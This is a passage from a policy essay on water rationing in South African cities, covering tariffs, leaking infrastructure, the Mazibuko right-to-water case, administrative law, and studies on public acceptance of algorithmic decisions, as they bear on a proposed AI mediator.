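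In its defence, the utility could point out that a household billed for an assumed 20 kl has no financial reason to use less, so raising the tariff won't reduce its use and the utility has few other ways to do so. This defence doesn't work for prepaid areas, where people pay for additional water before they use it and so notice the price sooner than other customers.

The new tariff has the same flaw as Cape Town's, in that people in larger households pay more for the same amount of water. It starts at R7.80 per kilolitre for the first 6 kl, which used to be free, and rises to R165.41 above 50 kl. If each person uses 50 litres a day, people in a home of four pay R12 a month each, and people in a home of ten pay R40. Households on the city's register of the poor still get free water, but a large, poor family that hasn't registered does not.

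Nobody was enforcing the restrictions, either. Twelve days after they began, Johannesburg Water and the city's police department still disagreed over whose job that was (Molete, 2026, *Joburg’s water restrictions aren’t being enforced as JMPD, Joburg Water at odds*). A resident who stopped watering the garden could see a neighbour keep watering without being penalised.

### Tshwane's tariff error

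Tshwane also buys water from Rand Water and adopted Level 2 restrictions in November, with fines of up to R5,000, according to eNCA's *Level 2 water restrictions hit Gauteng* (2026). Selane's *Tshwane level 2 water restrictions* (2026) reports that the city said its new tariffs were meant to discourage excessive use. But Slabbert found that a mistake in the tariffs could reward heavy users.

An earlier Tshwane schedule shows how such a tariff should work. In The Citizen's *Here is how much extra Tshwane would pay*, moving from Level 1 to Level 2 raises the bill for 25 kl by 29 percent, from R786 to R1,016. The highest rate for businesses doubles, from R51.70 per kilolitre to R103.38, so the largest users face the largest increase. A household that saves water but faces a larger increase than heavy users could reasonably conclude that the city is careless or dishonest.

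### What mediation can and can't fix

| Obstacle | Where it is worst | What would remove it | What a mediator could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little rain and late new supplies | Cape Town | Rain, new sources, lower use | Help people settle who cuts back, and by how much |
| Leaking pipes and reservoirs | Johannesburg | Money and repair crews | Help set the order of repairs and supply cuts |
| A wrong tariff | Tshwane | A corrected tariff | Nothing |
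| Disbelief | All three | Promises that residents can check | Collect the doubts and draft promises that answer them |

In Johannesburg a mediator could even do harm. If the city asked residents only how they should save 200 MLD, the mediator might produce a fair and popular statement about gardens and showers that left out the leaks. The residents would have agreed to make up for the city's neglect. They would need to be able to change the question and put the leaks first.

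If they did, there would be something to trade. Craig Sheridan, who leads water research at the University of the Witwatersrand, told King that tariff changes have to come with repairs, because people get upset when water is running down the road from a broken pipe. A mediator could draft a bargain in which, for example, the top tariff would rise in March only if the utility had repaired 5 of its 21 badly leaking reservoirs by then, and the extra income would pay for repairs to the next five. The council could adopt these terms itself, and residents could check whether they were met. Such a bargain is closer to the promises that worked in Ostrom's laboratory than a general appeal to save water is, though a later council could break it.

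A clear answer with the current dam levels may help someone who wrongly thinks that Cape Town's dams are full. But someone who doubts that Johannesburg will fix its pipes has decades of evidence for that doubt. An AI system that talked them out of it would leave them less well informed, so the city would have to earn their trust by making the repairs.

The mayor could settle the dispute over enforcement with an instruction, because the two organisations involved belong to the same city. The dispute would otherwise seem ideal for a mediator, since both organisations can keep a promise.

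### Authority, reasons and a right to water

Even a statement that every resident endorsed would not give anyone the power to ration water. To ration it legitimately, a city also needs legal authority, reasons it can defend, a hearing for those affected, a way to appeal, and officials whom voters can remove.

Johannesburg has legal authority for its restrictions under section 58(4) of its water by-laws. In Tshwane, by contrast, a court declared a city levy unlawful. The city had charged R194 a month to about 250,000 residents who didn't use its waste collection, calling them "freeloaders". *Cleaning levy relief* (Slabbert, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the city had to stop charging the levy and credit those who had paid, pending an appeal. Even a mediated compromise that most residents liked would have been unlawful if the city had no power to charge the levy.

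South Africa's Constitution limits what a city may decide about water. Section 27 gives everyone the right of access to sufficient water, and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to fulfil that right over time. The leading case on this right is *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*. Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents of Phiri, in Soweto, challenged the city's policy of giving each household 6 kl of free water a month, which is 25 litres per person a day in a household of eight. Once a household had used this, a prepaid meter stopped the flow until it bought more or the next month began. The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres per person a day, and the Supreme Court of Appeal lowered this to 42.

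In 2009 the Constitutional Court overturned both rulings. It declined to name an amount of water, because it thought elected governments were better placed than judges to decide what the right required at a given time. The court asked only whether the city's policy was reasonable, and found that it was, partly because the city had kept reviewing and improving the policy. It also accepted the prepaid meters, reasoning that they suspended the supply rather than ending it. Critics object that a right with no minimum gives a family very little to claim when its taps stop.

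No court has fixed a number of litres that an AI tool must guarantee to everyone. But under the judgment, a government should explain what it investigated, which alternatives it considered and why it chose as it did. A city that could say only "the system recommended this limit" would probably fail that test. It would have a better answer if it had compared several plans, as the dam software for the Nile does, and recorded why it chose one.

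The residents also argued that a fixed amount of water per household was unfair to large families. The city replied that it couldn't keep track of how many people lived on each property, and the court accepted this. A city would find it harder to give the same excuse today if an AI system could ask every household how many people live there and update the answers each month. The city would still have to deal with people who exaggerate the number to get more water.

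### Hearings, appeals and votes

Section 33 of the Constitution also gives people a right to administrative action that is lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, and to written reasons when it harms their rights. Under the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, which spells this out, officials should normally give a person notice and a chance to respond before making a decision that harms that person in particular, but they may depart from this when it is reasonable, for example when the matter is urgent. In Mazibuko, the Constitutional Court treated Johannesburg's citywide plan as an executive policy that the Act did not cover. A household can therefore expect more procedural protection against a flow restrictor on its own pipe than against a limit for the whole city.

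Under the Act, an official has up to 90 days after a request to give reasons, which is most of a summer. An LLM could write them in seconds, but it could write equally fluent reasons for a decision the official made on other grounds or without good reason. To prevent this, the city would have to record the meter readings, the rule and the official's judgement when it made the decision, and let the LLM explain only what was in that record.

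A separate law, the Protection of Personal Information Act, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated profiling. It allows some exceptions with safeguards, such as a chance to respond and information about how the system works. Using a tool to classify households as wasteful and restrict their water without human involvement would risk breaking this law. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it might satisfy the wording of the law but would give the household no real protection. An appeal to a person who can restore the flow the same day matters more to a family without water than a judge's review months later.

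Johannesburg's voters elected a council in early November, a few days after the utility proposed stricter limits but before the city imposed them. Muller said that all the major parties had made fixing the leaks a priority, which suggests that elections can exert some pressure. But that pressure is limited. No party has governed Johannesburg alone since 2016, so each can blame its partners, and voters normally have to wait five years for another chance. They can't vote out Rand Water or the company that supplies an AI model. The council has to take responsibility for the decision, because otherwise a mediator would give officials something else to blame.

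### Do people accept decisions from algorithms?

People seem much more willing to let AI advise a government than to let it decide. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge three ways of making EU decisions: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants tended to see the AI deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated the shared arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

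This supports using AI to draft options for a council, but the loss people saw was in participation, which an AI mediator is meant to improve. Keeping politicians in charge might not be enough, so a city would also have to show residents where their comments had changed the draft.

The participants in that experiment had nothing to lose, but rationing takes water from people. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told online workers about an algorithm that decided who would get a valuable qualification. Workers rated it as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the drop in ratings when workers learned that the algorithm was badly biased against certain groups.

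A high average approval rating for a rationing tool could therefore mean only that it had more winners than losers. Suppose 80 percent of households keep their normal supply and rate the tool 8 out of 10, while the 20 percent that lose water rate it 3. The average is 7, which looks like broad acceptance. A city should report the losers' rating separately and compare it with ratings from people who lose water under an official's decision, because losers will resent any system to some extent. In the flower game, players also preferred an explained rule to an unexplained AI, but the two also differed in other ways.

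Giving people a hearing can build trust, sometimes more than is warranted. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students do a task for which the experimenter set a target. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke only after the decision, with no chance of changing it, still thought it fairer than students who never spoke. A chatbot that collected comments from a million residents could likewise make the process seem fair even if the council ignored them all. The city could guard against this by consulting residents only on matters that are still undecided, and by publishing afterwards what it changed.

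None of these experiments tested water rationing, and all three came before today's AI systems. Attitudes may have shifted in either direction since then, so a city would need to test the attitudes of its own residents, ideally including some who had recently lost their water supply.

### Who would run the tool

Johannesburg Water has the data, but it would be asking residents to discuss restrictions that its own leaks helped make necessary. The city council has the authority, but it also receives the revenue. The national department and Rand Water set the limits that the cities are trying to meet. Each has a reason to prefer some answers over others, so none should write the mediator's instructions alone.

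The South African Human Rights Commission may be better placed. It is independent of the cities, and its recent investigation of water in the province found that Johannesburg's trouble lay in moving, storing and distributing water, not in a shortage of raw water. The commission would not need to be neutral about the causes of the crisis to run a fair process, though city officials might object, perhaps rightly, that it has already taken sides on them. It could publish the instructions, let the city and its critics each propose questions, and leave the decision to the council.

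Whoever ran the AI mediator would have to reach people without a good internet connection. A website would work best for residents of the suburbs, who already have associations to write letters for them. Staff with phones could let people answer questions by voice while they wait for tanker trucks, and free phone calls could reach people whose homes have no meter. This is slower than an online form, but a tool that collected answers mainly from connected households might miss effects of the restrictions that are more serious than brown lawns.

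Johannesburg's residents speak isiZulu, Sesotho, Setswana and several other languages, and a model that works best in English may lose detail from complaints in the others. The organisers should test for this separately. They could have fluent speakers write the same complaint in each language and see whether the summary gives it the same meaning and weight. If it doesn't, people should read the comments in that language until the supplier fixes the problem.

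### When the supplier uses the same water

AI companies may also have a stake in the outcome, because many data centres use water for cooling. *Emergent Spatial Traps in the Coevolutionary Commons* (Malčić, Roy and Waronig, 2026) cites research showing that data centres can use millions of litres a day and are often in regions already short of water. The researchers simulated 50 households and 50 units of data-centre demand sharing local water sources. A household that holds back uses 1,000 litres a day, and a data-centre unit that holds back uses 20,000. Either can choose to use 50% more.

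The payoffs depend on how full the nearby source is, with n running from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). If others hold back, then

- holding back pays 5 − 2n
- taking more pays 3 + 2n

The two payoffs are equal when n is 0.5. Holding back therefore gives the higher payoff when the source is less than half full, and taking more does when it is fuller than that. If others take more, the payoffs are 1 − n and n, so the threshold is the same.

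In a simulation, Malčić and colleagues found that restraint was most common when water was scarce and its level responded strongly to what users did. Larger reserves could weaken restraint because the damage from overuse took longer to show. Much of this result follows from the payoffs, which reward restraint only when water is low. The simulation also assigns data centres about 95 percent of all water use, far more than in a real city.

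The assumption is still useful because it shows what real data centres lack, which is an incentive to use less water when dams are low. A data centre earns as much from its servers when the dams are 30 percent full as when they are 90 percent full, unless the city raises the price of its water or limits its supply. A council that wants data centres to cut back has to create that incentive by applying its restriction levels to them and publishing their meter readings. WaterCAN has asked Johannesburg to monitor large commercial users first, and a data centre would be an obvious place to start.

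One data centre that uses a million litres a day takes about 0.1 percent of Cape Town's supply, so it would hardly change the date of a Day Zero. But that is the same amount as 20,000 people use on 50 litres a day, and residents would notice if the data centre's owner also ran the system that summarised their views on who should cut back. Even if the owner did nothing dishonest, residents would suspect bias if a summary gave little space to complaints about industrial users, and the city would have trouble proving them wrong.

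The city could avoid most of this by choosing a supplier with no data centre on the same water system, or by having a university run an openly available model on its own computers. If it had no good alternative, it could have a second company's model also summarise all comments about business use, publish both summaries, and let people read the originals. The contract should also rule out any discount or exemption on the supplier's own water.
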